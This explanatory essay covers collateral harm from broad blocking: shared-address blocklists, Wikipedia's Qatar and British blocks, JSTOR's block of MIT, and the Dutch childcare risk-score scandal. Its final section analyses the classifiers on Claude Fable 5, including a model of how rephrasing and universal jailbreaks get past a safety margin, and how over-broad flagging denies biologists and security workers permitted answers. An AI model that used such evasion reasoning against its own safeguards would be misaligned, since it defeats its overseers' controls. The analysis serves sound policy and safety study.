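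To find reassigned addresses, they used logs from the same kind of measuring device that Giotsas and Fayed used, and picked out networks where a device's address changed about once a day. About 22,700 listed addresses were in these networks. These addresses stayed on a blocklist for about three days on average, so for most of that time the listing probably affected customers who had nothing to do with the original offence. The longest listings lasted 44 days, the whole of the longer observation period, so the true maximum could be greater. Most of the devices were in Europe and North America, so this part of the study provides little evidence about the regions where addresses are scarcest.

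The researchers also surveyed 65 network operators, 59% of whom used blocklists to block traffic directly. Of the 34 who answered the questions about address reuse, 19 thought CGNAT made the lists less accurate and 26 thought reassignment did. Some operators had written exceptions for address ranges they believed were reassigned often, and one checked its own addresses against the lists before giving them to new customers. The respondents were a small group of volunteers from mailing lists, but many of them knew about the problem.

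A blocked person has few options. At the time, Cloudflare advised restarting the device or asking the provider for another address. APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), a post for the Asia-Pacific address registry, points out that a new address may be impossible to get or too expensive.

### Wikipedia's blocks in Qatar and Britain

Wikipedia lets people edit without an account, and for most of its history it identified them publicly by their internet addresses. Volunteer administrators can block an address from editing, though people using it can still read the site.

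Around New Year 2007, a Wikipedia administrator imposed a month-long block on an internet address after an automated program reversed an edit from it that had blanked a page. The address belonged to a proxy that carried most of the internet traffic from Qatar, a country of about 900,000 people with a single provider. The Associated Press found in the site's logs that administrators had already blocked the country three times since November, for 48, 31 and 24 hours (*Wikipedia Blocks Posts from Qatar*, 2007).

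Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, called newspaper reports that it had banned Qatar "completely false". *In the news* (2007), in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, reports that registered users could still edit and that the provider's mobile service used a different proxy. Nearly 200 edits had come from the blocked address in December, so the block probably stopped only a few people on any given day. But at first it also prevented people from creating accounts, so newcomers could not avoid the block by registering. Administrators soon relaxed that restriction, and Wales said that the whole block lasted less than 12 hours. A spokesman apologised and said that Wikipedia was looking for a way to block individual users in Qatar without blocking everyone.

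A larger case followed in Britain in December 2008. The Internet Watch Foundation, which keeps a list of web pages with child sexual abuse images, added two Wikipedia pages about a 1976 rock album because it considered the cover potentially illegal. Most large British providers block the pages on this list. To block two pages without blocking the whole site, they sent their customers' Wikipedia traffic through proxies that checked each request. All of a provider's customers then reached Wikipedia from a handful of addresses. When administrators blocked those addresses to stop vandals, they blocked every unregistered editor at the provider. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Technical aspects of the censoring of Wikipedia* (2008), a post by security researchers at Cambridge, these editors could not register either, because their address was blocked.

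Wikipedia's editors recorded the repair in *Administrators' noticeboard/2008 IWF action*. Some proxies attach the customer's original address to each request, but anyone can forge this information, so Wikipedia accepts it only from proxies on a trusted list. On 8 December it added the providers that supplied original addresses, such as Sky and Demon, and could then tell their customers apart again. It still could not do so for customers of BT, Virgin Media and TalkTalk, which did not supply the addresses. This was avoidable, since Virgin Media had previously run more than 200 proxies that did pass on original addresses, with little trouble for Wikipedia. Editors also asked administrators to keep account creation open on the affected addresses and block only unregistered editing, as they had done for Qatar. The Internet Watch Foundation removed the pages from its blocklist on 9 December.

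### Exemptions and African editors

In 2008, Wikipedia introduced the *IP block exemption*, which lets an individual registered editor keep working from an address that administrators have blocked even for logged-in users. The Signpost's *IP block exemption* (2008) reports that several early recipients shared a range of addresses with a vandal. The exemption corrects an address block for one user at a time. It works well for people Wikipedia's volunteers already know, but less well for someone who wants to make a first edit.

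Blocks on shared addresses became a serious problem for Wikipedia editors in Africa. Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, has long blocked *open proxies*, which anyone can use to hide their address. More recently, *peer-to-peer proxy* services have begun to send their customers' traffic through other people's home connections. If one person behind a shared CGNAT address takes part in such a service, a block on the proxy stops everyone behind that address from editing.

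According to *Proxy blocks* (2022), a post on Wikimedia's blog, a program on the English Wikipedia placed more than 5.7 million blocks from March 2020 onwards, of which only about 165,000 were still active in December 2022. Monthly blocks covering all Wikimedia sites rose from 33,000 in July 2021 to 415,000 in August.

A companion post, also called *Proxy blocks* (2022), describes the effects in Ghana and Nigeria, where most providers use CGNAT and few addresses remained unblocked. A newcomer had to email the *stewards*, volunteers who manage blocks across all the sites. The 38 stewards had a long backlog. Some applicants had to make three separate requests, one for an account and two for different exemptions. The instructions were available in relatively few languages, and some people assumed the block was aimed at them personally.

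An exemption can take days, so the process works especially badly for edit-a-thons, where a group meets for a few hours to learn to edit. *The Effects of IP Address Block*, a session at Wikimania, the movement's annual conference, describes workshops where organisers and participants all lost the ability to edit at the same time.

Most of this evidence consists of editors' accounts. *Proxy blocks* acknowledges that there is hardly any data on how much abuse comes through peer-to-peer proxies or how many innocent people the blocks affect. The accounts are credible because they come from the places where CGNAT is most common, but they are not enough to determine whether the blocks did more harm than good.

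The stewards stopped copying the English Wikipedia program's blocks to other sites in April 2022, after these complaints. By December only about 29,000 of the more than 2.8 million blocks they had placed in two years were still active. Organisers can also ask in advance for an exception to the limit on new accounts from one address. For a three-hour event in March 2026 with about ten people, the organiser had to supply the date, the times and two internet addresses in a request on Wikimedia Phabricator, the movement's task tracker, and a volunteer had to edit the site's configuration. This is manageable for a venue with its own connection, but it would be much harder if participants connected through their own phones, since the organiser would not know their carriers' addresses beforehand.

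### Temporary accounts

In November 2025 the English Wikipedia stopped showing the internet addresses of people who edit without logging in. More than a thousand other Wikimedia sites had already made the change (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025, *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*). The software now gives each of these editors a *temporary account* with a name such as ~2025-01234-78. According to Wikipedia's page on temporary accounts, the change is meant to protect editors' privacy and safety, including from the risk of political persecution in some countries.

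Administrators can also block a temporary account, which is narrower than blocking an address. But a vandal who can get a new temporary account can evade that block, so the address still matters, and administrators and certain other editors can still look it up. *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* (Sifaoui, 2025) describes a December 2025 policy that permits this only for dealing with vandalism, spam, harassment and other violations. Blocks on addresses can therefore still harm innocent people, though they no longer have to publish their address to edit.

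### JSTOR and MIT

Collateral blocking can also happen where addresses are plentiful. In 2010 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had nearly 16.8 million addresses to itself, and JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals, blocked all of them because of one person. *Report to the President* (Abelson, Diamond and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the events for MIT.

On the evening of 25 September 2010, JSTOR's engineers noticed heavy downloading from MIT, which reached more than 450,000 articles in 11 hours and overloaded a server. They responded with wider and wider blocks.

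| Date | What JSTOR blocked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | One address | The downloads continued from another address |
| 26 September | A range of 256 addresses | JSTOR restored access after MIT traced the activity to a visitor and predicted that it would not recur |
| 9 to 12 October | All of MIT | The downloads stopped after about 8,000 articles, and the campus lost JSTOR for three days |
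| 26 December | A range used in one building, apart from one address that received worthless files | The downloads continued from an address outside the range |

JSTOR had good reasons for the drastic October block. Half the servers in one data centre had failed, and engineers feared a worldwide outage. They also could not single out the laptop responsible. It deleted its JSTOR cookie, the small file that identifies a returning browser, after every download, so it looked like thousands of different machines. Blocking the campus protected readers at every other institution within hours.

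But the downloads resumed in late November, at a slower pace that JSTOR's monitoring did not detect for about a month. They reached more than 4.3 million by early January, over nine times the number on the first night.

MIT was better able to find the person. Its libraries dealt with 65 cases of excessive use that academic year, and a warning email nearly always ended them. This user had registered as a guest with a disposable email address, so a warning could not reach him. MIT cancelled the laptop's network registration, but he slightly changed the identifier it presented to the network and registered again. On 4 January 2011 a network engineer followed a cable in a basement closet to a laptop under a cardboard box, and two days later police arrested the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz. Federal prosecutors charged him that July, and he died in January 2013.

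On 10 January 2011 MIT began to require a login for JSTOR. Staff and students could log in from their own computers, but guests, who had been able to use JSTOR from any computer on the campus network, now had to use a computer in a library. MIT had been ready to make the change in October, but JSTOR asked it to wait until the site had a message explaining the change, which pushed the start past the winter holiday. Both organisations wanted to avoid inconveniencing users, and most of the downloading took place during the delay.

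### Why operators still block addresses

An operator often has only an internet address to identify a user by. *What's happening with proxy blocks?* (2022), another post in the Wikimedia series, explains that some websites track visitors with cookies, but Wikipedia's tools against abuse rely almost entirely on addresses. Cookies would not have helped JSTOR, because the laptop kept deleting them.

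Blocking an address is also fast and takes few resources. In *Improving the Accuracy of Blocklists by Aggregation and Address Reuse Detection*, Ramanathan, Yu and colleagues (2020) describe blocklists as an emergency response to new or very large attacks, because network equipment can check addresses at full speed. If an attack takes a website down, innocent visitors lose access anyway, so for attacks that flood a site with traffic, the researchers recommend blocking every listed address, even when other people share it. For spam they prefer *greylisting*, in which a mail server temporarily refuses a message and accepts it if the sender's server tries again later.

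These are good arguments for short blocks. The harm to innocent people grows each day a block lasts, but most of the benefit comes in the first few hours, before the attacker gives up or moves to another address. Wikipedia's page on blocking IP addresses advises administrators to block most addresses for no more than a few hours, and to treat blocks as protection, not punishment. By that standard, a month was far too long a block for one page blanked from Qatar. The page also suggests contacting an organisation before blocking it for long, and being generous with organisations that help to control their own users, which is roughly how JSTOR and MIT eventually solved their problem.

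### VPN and Tor users

Giotsas and colleagues think people behind CGNAT have a stronger claim to lenient treatment than VPN users, because they did not choose to share an address. A VPN user can often switch the VPN off. VPNs are also more useful to an attacker, who can move to a server in another country as soon as a website blocks the current one.

According to Wikipedia's page on IP block exemption, people who want to edit through a VPN must apply for an exemption from a separate group of volunteers who have access to technical data about accounts. The rules are stricter for Tor, a network that hides a user's address by relaying traffic through several computers. Administrators are automatically exempt from other address blocks, but not from blocks on Tor.

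Choice is a rough test, however. Editors in China may need a proxy to reach Wikipedia, and *Proxy blocks* describes the series of exemptions they have to request. Employees may have to use their company's VPN. Peer-to-peer proxies make the distinction even harder to draw, because traffic from a paying proxy customer and from an ordinary household can come from the same address.

Miller's provider had this problem in 2025, when data services suddenly began to label many of its shared addresses as VPNs or proxies. Miller found no service that listed them as sources of abuse. Dobbins (2025), in *Sudden surge in CGNAT blacklisting*, replied that attackers send so much abuse through VPNs and proxies that companies now flag them more aggressively, and that some of the provider's customers might be part of a proxy network without knowing it. Both could be right, but even if a few households were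 relaying traffic for strangers, up to 255 others behind the same address were not.

### What the remedies cost

Cloudflare's main remedy is to detect shared addresses and apply higher rate limits to them. By 2021 it had identified about 500,000 such addresses, and it planned to raise their limits cautiously so that attackers could not bypass them. But an attacker behind CGNAT gets the higher limit too. If a website allows 100 requests a minute from an ordinary address and 1,600 from a shared one that carries sixteen times the traffic, one attacker could use nearly all of the 1,600 when few other people are online. A smaller increase protects the website better but blocks more innocent people at busy times. The threefold gap that Cloudflare reported in 2025 suggests that the increase was too cautious, or that many customers' rules did not use it.

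Another option is to give suspicious visitors a test instead of blocking them. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) reports that a trial of hCaptcha, a service that tries to tell people from bots, was effective against automated abuse on several Wikipedias. Innocent people who are wrongly flagged are then delayed and annoyed rather than blocked, as long as they can pass the test. But the test does little to stop vandals, who are often human.

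Wider use of IPv6 would remove the address shortage that led to CGNAT. *What's happening with proxy blocks?* describes its author's home, which had its own range of IPv6 addresses that had not changed for about four months, so a block on that range would have affected one household. However, IPv6 allows devices to change their addresses at random for privacy, and Cloudflare expects that addresses will eventually reveal nothing about who is using them.

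If everyone has to log in, a service can block one account without affecting others who share its address. But this meant that MIT's guests had to go to the library, and Wikipedia would probably lose many people who correct a mistake without wanting to join. Logins also work only if accounts are well controlled. Most of MIT's other cases of excessive downloading involved misused credentials, and a site with open registration has to stop banned users from signing up again. Wikipedia does this partly by limiting how many accounts people can create from one address, which again penalises those who share one.

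## Risk scores in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, even though it knew the name, home address and family of every parent who received the benefit. Websites that block shared addresses do so partly because they don't know who is using them. Most of the accused parents had low incomes, and people from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A parliamentary committee, the national ombudsman, government auditors and the data protection authority all investigated, so the case is unusually well documented.

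The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare, and the amount depends on the parents' income. About 583,000 households received it, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report on the case by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. The benefits office, a branch of the tax administration, pays an advance within eight weeks of an application and usually checks the details much later. This helps parents pay their childcare bills on time, but it makes fraud easy. In one notorious case, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Politicians had been pressing for tougher action on fraud since 2011, and the Bulgarian case added to the pressure.

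### The risk classification model

In 2013 the benefits office began using a *risk classification model*, which compared each new application, and each change to an existing one, with past examples of correct and incorrect applications. As Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes it, training produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance from the family's home to the childcare location. The points added up to a risk score between 0 and 1. Each month the 100 applications with the highest scores went to caseworkers for a manual check. The benefits office gave the ombudsman a slightly different account. It said that caseworkers in principle checked every application that scored above 0.8, and then the highest-scoring applications below that.

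The caseworkers could not see which indicators had produced a score. They could withhold the payment and ask the parent for documents. If they approved the application, the office paid the benefit and any arrears.

One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. On the May 2018 scorecard, its two possible values were nine points apart, though nobody can tell how much that mattered without the points for the other indicators. The director of the benefits office said not being Dutch raised the risk score but could not produce a high score by itself. The model treated a Dutch citizen with a second nationality as Dutch, and it did not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

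The office removed this indicator in October 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped predict incorrect applications. The tax administration said that better public information and an improved application form had reduced mistakes. If that is right, the indicator had probably been reflecting difficulty with the form more than dishonesty, and improvements for every applicant had made it useless.

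Most victims presumably came under suspicion in ways other than selection by the model. The government has recognised more than 43,000 parents as victims. At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected about 7,000 between the start of 2013 and October 2018, and some of those must have contained real errors. It may have selected more than 100 in months when many scores exceeded 0.8.

### How a suspicion became a debt

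One of those ways was through a childcare provider. In 2013 the tax administration set up a team to find people who organised benefit fraud, and the team concentrated on childcare organisations. It could begin an investigation because of incomplete contracts, inconsistencies in childminders' hours, or logins to several parents' accounts from one internet address in quick succession. A childminding agency that helped parents with their forms could easily produce the same login pattern.

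Officials then treated many parents as suspects without looking properly at their cases. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, lists five signs of such treatment that assessors now look for:

- an official stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case
- an official demanded too wide a range of documents
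- the parent faced a "zero tolerance" investigation
- an official noticed that information was missing and did not ask for it
- an official refused or reduced the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

People made all of these decisions, and a risk score could at most have prompted them. When officials stopped payments to parents because of the childcare agency they used, this was collateral blocking, with enforcement applied to the agency as a whole.

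The "all or nothing" rule made the consequences much worse. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and those who could not prove they had paid their full share lost the whole year's benefit. Suppose a family had a bill of €12,000 and received €10,000 in benefit, but could document only €11,500 of payments. The family would owe the full €10,000, compared with about €417 under a proportional rule. If the office also decided that the parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it refused them an affordable repayment plan.

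The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the rule for years. In October 2019 it reversed itself and held that the law allowed a proportional reduction. The parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), therefore blamed the courts and parliament as well as ministers and officials. The rule may well have ruined more families than the risk scores did, although it named no group and involved no algorithm.

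The tax administration also kept a fraud blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). Between November 2013 and February 2020 it held records on at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesses. Some entries concerned proven fraud, but others recorded only a suspicion or a request for information from another government body. Staff consulted the list when they assessed tax returns and benefit applications, built risk models, and considered fines for people with unpaid debts, so an unproven suspicion in one office could count against someone in several others.

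### The regulator's findings and fines

In July 2017 the tax administration told the data protection authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits office admitted in April 2019 that this was incorrect or incomplete.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three unlawful uses of nationality. The benefits office had unnecessarily kept Dutch citizens' second nationalities on file, used nationality in its risk model, and used it in searches for organised fraud. The authority also found the last two uses discriminatory.

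Nationality had some relevance, because foreign parents qualify for the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, but the model's indicator did not test for lawful residence. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that the office could have asked whether the applicant was Dutch, was an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or had a valid residence permit. The minister accepted the findings and conceded that the indicator had no proper objective basis.

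The fraud searches were cruder than the model. In 2014 officials retrieved the records of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, including those who were also Dutch. Of these, 6,074 had applied for childcare benefit. A similar search for Bulgarians found 363. Officials argued that a shared nationality could point to an organised group, but the authority found nothing in their searches to support this.

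In 2022 the authority imposed another €3.7 million in fines over the blacklist. Both sums came from public money, so the fines were probably useful mainly for the published findings.

### Compensation in 2025 and 2026

Parents could apply for compensation until the end of 2023, with some exceptions for late applications. *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), the finance ministry's progress report, describes the state of the compensation scheme on 31 December 2025.

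| | Number |
|---|---|
| Parents who had applied | 69,577 |
| Completed assessments, including parents who withdrew | 69,218 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Payments of at least €30,000 | 43,301 |
| Average award | €40,418 |

The award includes 25% of the amount the parent wrongly lost and €500 for every half-year the problem lasted, with a minimum of €30,000. At the average award, the total comes to nearly €1.8 billion, before compensation for further losses such as a house or a business.

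The compensation process has also made errors. A quick first check missed about 14,740 victims, roughly a third of the total, and the government recognised them only after a fuller assessment in which they could tell their own story. By the end of 2025 the compensation office had received 19,903 objections to its decisions and closed 11,200. Nearly half of those closed ended without a formal ruling, often through a settlement. Of those that received a ruling, 37% succeeded at least partly.

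Some errors may also have favoured parents. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. State secretary Sandra Palmen rejected the claim in a letter from the Ministerie van Financiën, because the postal records behind it show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. She refused to reopen the cases, since that would put every parent through the assessment again. Her choice seems reasonable after what happened to the parents, but it means nobody will find out how many awards were mistaken.

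More than 20,000 parents had claimed compensation for further losses by June 2026, and the ministry expected about 26,000 in total. Palmen estimated that the committee that first handled these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the government moved the parents to faster routes. It aimed to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. In *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), a letter to parliament republished by 1848.nl in October, the government acknowledged that this target was at risk.

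### Why deleting nationality is not enough

The benefits office eventually deleted nationality from the model, but other data can still act as a *proxy* for it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines a proxy as a feature that correlates with something else. A postcode, for example, may correlate with nationality or ethnicity.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 applicants are foreign nationals and 800 are Dutch. One postcode is home to 140 of the foreign nationals and 60 of the Dutch applicants. A model with no data on nationality selects everyone in that postcode, which is 70% of the foreign nationals and 7.5% of the Dutch applicants.

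Language and income can have the same effect. Someone who reads Dutch poorly is more likely to fill in a field incorrectly, so a model built to find incorrect forms may learn to select immigrants from the pattern of their mistakes. Families on low incomes receive larger benefits, so a model built to find large overpayments will tend to select them, and therefore to select more people from any ethnic group that is poorer on average. These features may in fact predict errors, which makes them harder to dismiss than nationality. The office would have to show that using each one is worth the unequal burden it creates.

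Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) covers a second Dutch case, at DUO, the agency that pays student grants. DUO looked for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. Its risk profile used age, type of education and the distance between the student's address and the parents' address. The profile contained no data on nationality or origin, but it selected students with a migration background disproportionately often.

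Deleting the protected attribute also makes such effects harder to find, because an auditor can't compare false positives between Dutch and foreign applicants without knowing who belongs to which group. One solution is to withhold that information from the model and caseworkers, and let an auditor use it only for testing.

Even after nationality was removed, the regulator asked the tax administration in August 2025 for a plan to test its selection tools, partly against the European rules on automated decisions (Ministerie van Financiën, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie*, 2025). The tax administration was still under intensified supervision in March 2026, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026).

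### Feedback from selective inspection

A risk model can also reflect whom inspectors chose to check in the past. The minister told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that nationality was included in the model because of findings from earlier inspections. If officials had inspected foreign applicants more often, they would have found more errors among them, even if Dutch applicants made errors just as often.

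Suppose two groups each send in 10,000 applications, and 5% of each group's applications are incorrect. Inspectors check 800 applications from the first group and find 40 errors, then check 200 from the second and find 10. If the office records every unchecked application as correct, the first group appears to have four times the error rate of the second. Inspectors who follow a model trained on these records will again focus on the first group and find most of the errors there.

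Counting errors per inspection would remove the illusion in this example, since the rate is 5% in both groups. But if inspectors had chosen the most suspicious cases in one group and ordinary cases in the other, only a random sample could reveal the true rates.

### When measures of fairness conflict

Even with accurate data and no proxies, a score can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness if one group really does make more errors than another. Chouldechova shows why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), using an identity that holds for any group:

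FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In this case:

- p is the *base rate*, the share of the group's applications that are incorrect
- TPR is the true-positive rate, the share of incorrect applications that the model flags
- FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of correct applications that the model flags
- PPV is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged applications that are incorrect.

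The identity follows from counting. In a group of N applications, the model flags TPR × p × N incorrect applications. For each of these, it also wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV correct ones. Dividing the total number of wrongly flagged applications by the (1 − p) × N correct applications gives the false-positive rate.

If two groups have different values of p, and the model has the same PPV and TPR for both, their false-positive rates must differ unless the model never flags a correct application or never catches an incorrect one. The table shows an invented example with 10,000 applications from each group, in which the model always catches 60% of the incorrect ones.

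| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect applications | 1,000 (p = 10%) | 500 (p = 5%) |
| Incorrect applications flagged | 600 | 300 |
| **If PPV is 50% in both groups** | | |
| Correct applications flagged | 600 | 300 |
| False-positive rate | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| **If the false-positive rate is 5% in both groups** | | |
| Correct applications flagged | 450 | 475 |
| PPV | 57% | 39% |

With equal PPV, a flag is equally strong evidence in both groups, but an honest member of group A is about twice as likely to be flagged as an honest member of group B. If the false-positive rates are equal instead, honest people in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, but a flag is much weaker evidence against someone in group B. The second arrangement satisfies equalized odds.

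Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). It is reasonable to want a score of 0.3 to mean a 30% chance of an error in every group. Applicants with correct forms should also receive the same average score in every group, and so should applicants with incorrect forms. A score can meet all three demands only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

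Inspectors will care most about positive predictive value, because it determines how much of their work is wasted. An honest applicant has more reason to care about the false-positive rate, especially when a flag can lead to a demand for €10,000. If a flag led only to a request for one invoice, the choice between the two measures would matter much less.

The conflict does not excuse the Dutch model. It arises when groups have different base rates, and the benefits office had no sound evidence that foreign nationals committed more fraud.

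### The case for risk targeting

A serious argument for risk scores is that they can spare most honest people an inspection. Suppose 5% of 100,000 applications are incorrect and the office wants to find 1,000 of the incorrect ones. With random checks, it would need to inspect about 20,000 applications, 19,000 of them correct. If half of the applications a model selects are incorrect, the office needs only 2,000 inspections and inspects 1,000 honest families. Without risk scores, the office would therefore have to inspect many more innocent people or find far fewer incorrect applications.

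But this works only if the model is as good as the office thinks. To check that, the office has to inspect some applications at random, regardless of score. With a random sample of 1,000, it could estimate a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points and would find kinds of error the model was never trained to detect. About 950 more honest families would go through an inspection, but the total would still be about a tenth of what random checks alone would require. Comparing small groups would take larger samples.

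The office also needs to give reasons. The Dutch caseworkers knew that the model had singled out an application but not why. Not knowing the details may keep a caseworker from being prejudiced by them, but these caseworkers still had grounds for suspicion and no way to judge whether those grounds were sound. Parents need reasons too, because someone who hears only that their application is "high risk" won't know that they could fix the problem by sending a missing contract.

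Finally, the argument assumes that an inspection does little harm to an honest person. Withholding a payment is reversible in principle, but a family may lose its childcare place if the check takes months, so the office needs a short deadline for finishing it. Reclaiming several years of benefit is far harder to reverse, so the office should not do it until someone has examined the individual case and the parents have had a real chance to respond.

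## One classifier for every user: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic ran the same automated checks on every user's requests to Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose AI model it released in June 2026. This is about as close to a purely uniform policy as a large AI service has come, and almost the opposite of the Dutch benefits office's attempt to pick out suspicious families.

Anthropic offers the same model in two versions. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations, while Fable 5 is available to everyone. The model is extremely good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic worries that it could also help a well-resourced group with dangerous biological research. On earlier models, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but on Fable 5 they caught most requests about biology and chemistry.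 Other classifiers looked for cyberattacks and for *distillation*, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one.

### What happens to a flagged request

The classifiers check what the user asks and what the model produces. If one fires, Anthropic's apps switch from Fable 5 to a less capable model and show a notice naming that model. At launch the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8, but biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5.

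According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, flagged requests sent through the company's programming interface fail and return a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback. When the classifier flags a request by mistake, a developer's customer may therefore get no answer, while an app user still gets one of somewhat lower quality.

A false positive can also affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and it may return to the weaker model if the flagged message is still part of the conversation. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can cause a flag.

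### The safety margin

Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many requests that it knew were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a *safety margin*. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

An invented example shows why this helps when a classifier partly fails. Suppose each request has a true level of danger, d, between 0 and 100. The classifier's score equals d plus a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the safeguard acts when the score reaches a threshold t. The chance that it misses the request is

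P(miss) = Φ((t − d) / 10)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Let a seriously harmful request have a danger of 80, and a harmless request that merely sounds a bit alarming have a danger of 55. Then suppose an attacker finds a way of phrasing requests that lowers every score by 15 points.

| Threshold | Harmful request missed | Harmful request missed after the attacker's rephrasing | Harmless request flagged |
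|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (no margin) | 50% | 93% | 0.6% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 31% | 31% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 7% | 69% |

Without a margin, rephrasing gets nearly everything past the safeguard. With a threshold of 50, the attacker mostly gains access to requests that originally scored between 50 and 65, which are of little use for an attack. But the safeguard then flags more than two thirds of the harmless requests that sound alarming.

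The margin has limits. If the classifier's errors are independent, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 50% chance of getting past even the threshold of 50. A *universal jailbreak*, a method that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, might lower the score by 50 points, and the safeguard would then miss about 98% of harmful requests at that threshold. Anthropic therefore also trains the model to decline dangerous requests and analyses patterns of misuse afterwards. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. At the end of June, Anthropic believed that every jailbreak reported by then had reached only the margin or requests of ambiguous harm.

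Anthropic chose to release the model sooner, with safeguards it knew were too broad, rather than wait until its classifiers were more precise. It argued that waiting would have delayed access by weeks or months for people outside the affected fields for no reason. This argument is reasonable, but it means that biologists and security workers bore the burden of everyone else's earlier access.

### How often requests fell back

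At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, lists the higher rates that outside testers saw.

| Test | Share of tasks that fell back or that the model refused |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a mix of ten tests | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions | 9% |
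| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible with Anthropic's. Tests of AI models contain far more science than ordinary use does, and most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions. But the figures show that we can learn little about any particular field from an average.

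Vals AI's results also show that a fallback did little harm compared with a plain refusal on graduate-level science questions. Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice on a test of these questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the combined score was 93.18%, the second best of any model. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score dropped to 55.56%, in 94th place. The gap means that at least 37% of the test consisted of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly.

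The loss is probably greater on long tasks, because Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the work. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted some or all of the work to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so this is only rough evidence.

### A poet, a nurse and a security engineer

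The same rule can have little effect on one person and make the model nearly useless to another. In the following invented example, 1,000 people each have 20 sessions a week.

| User | Number of users | Sessions with a fallback | Fallbacks per person each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poet | 950 | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| Nurse | 30 | 50% | 10 |
| Security engineer | 20 | 80% | 16 |

Fallbacks occur in an average of 3.6% of sessions, which is under 5%, but the nurses and engineers get 87% of them while making up only 5% of users. A poet sees a fallback about once every ten weeks, perhaps because of a poem about poison, while an engineer sees several every working day.

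The classifiers' rules don't mention nurses or engineers, but both groups ask more often about the subjects the classifiers cover, so this is a disparate impact by profession. Whether it is unfair depends partly on the alternatives. If Anthropic blocked any account that collected five flags in a week, as in the worked example near the start, almost every nurse and engineer here would lose their account in the first week. Under Fable 5's rule, they keep their accounts and still get answers from a good model. A uniform fallback is much gentler on the innocent people who are flagged most often, because repeated flags don't lead to a harsher penalty. It also gives attackers no reason to open more accounts.

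But the arrangement has drawbacks even for people whom no classifier flags. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because doing so would have meant handing over its secret questions.

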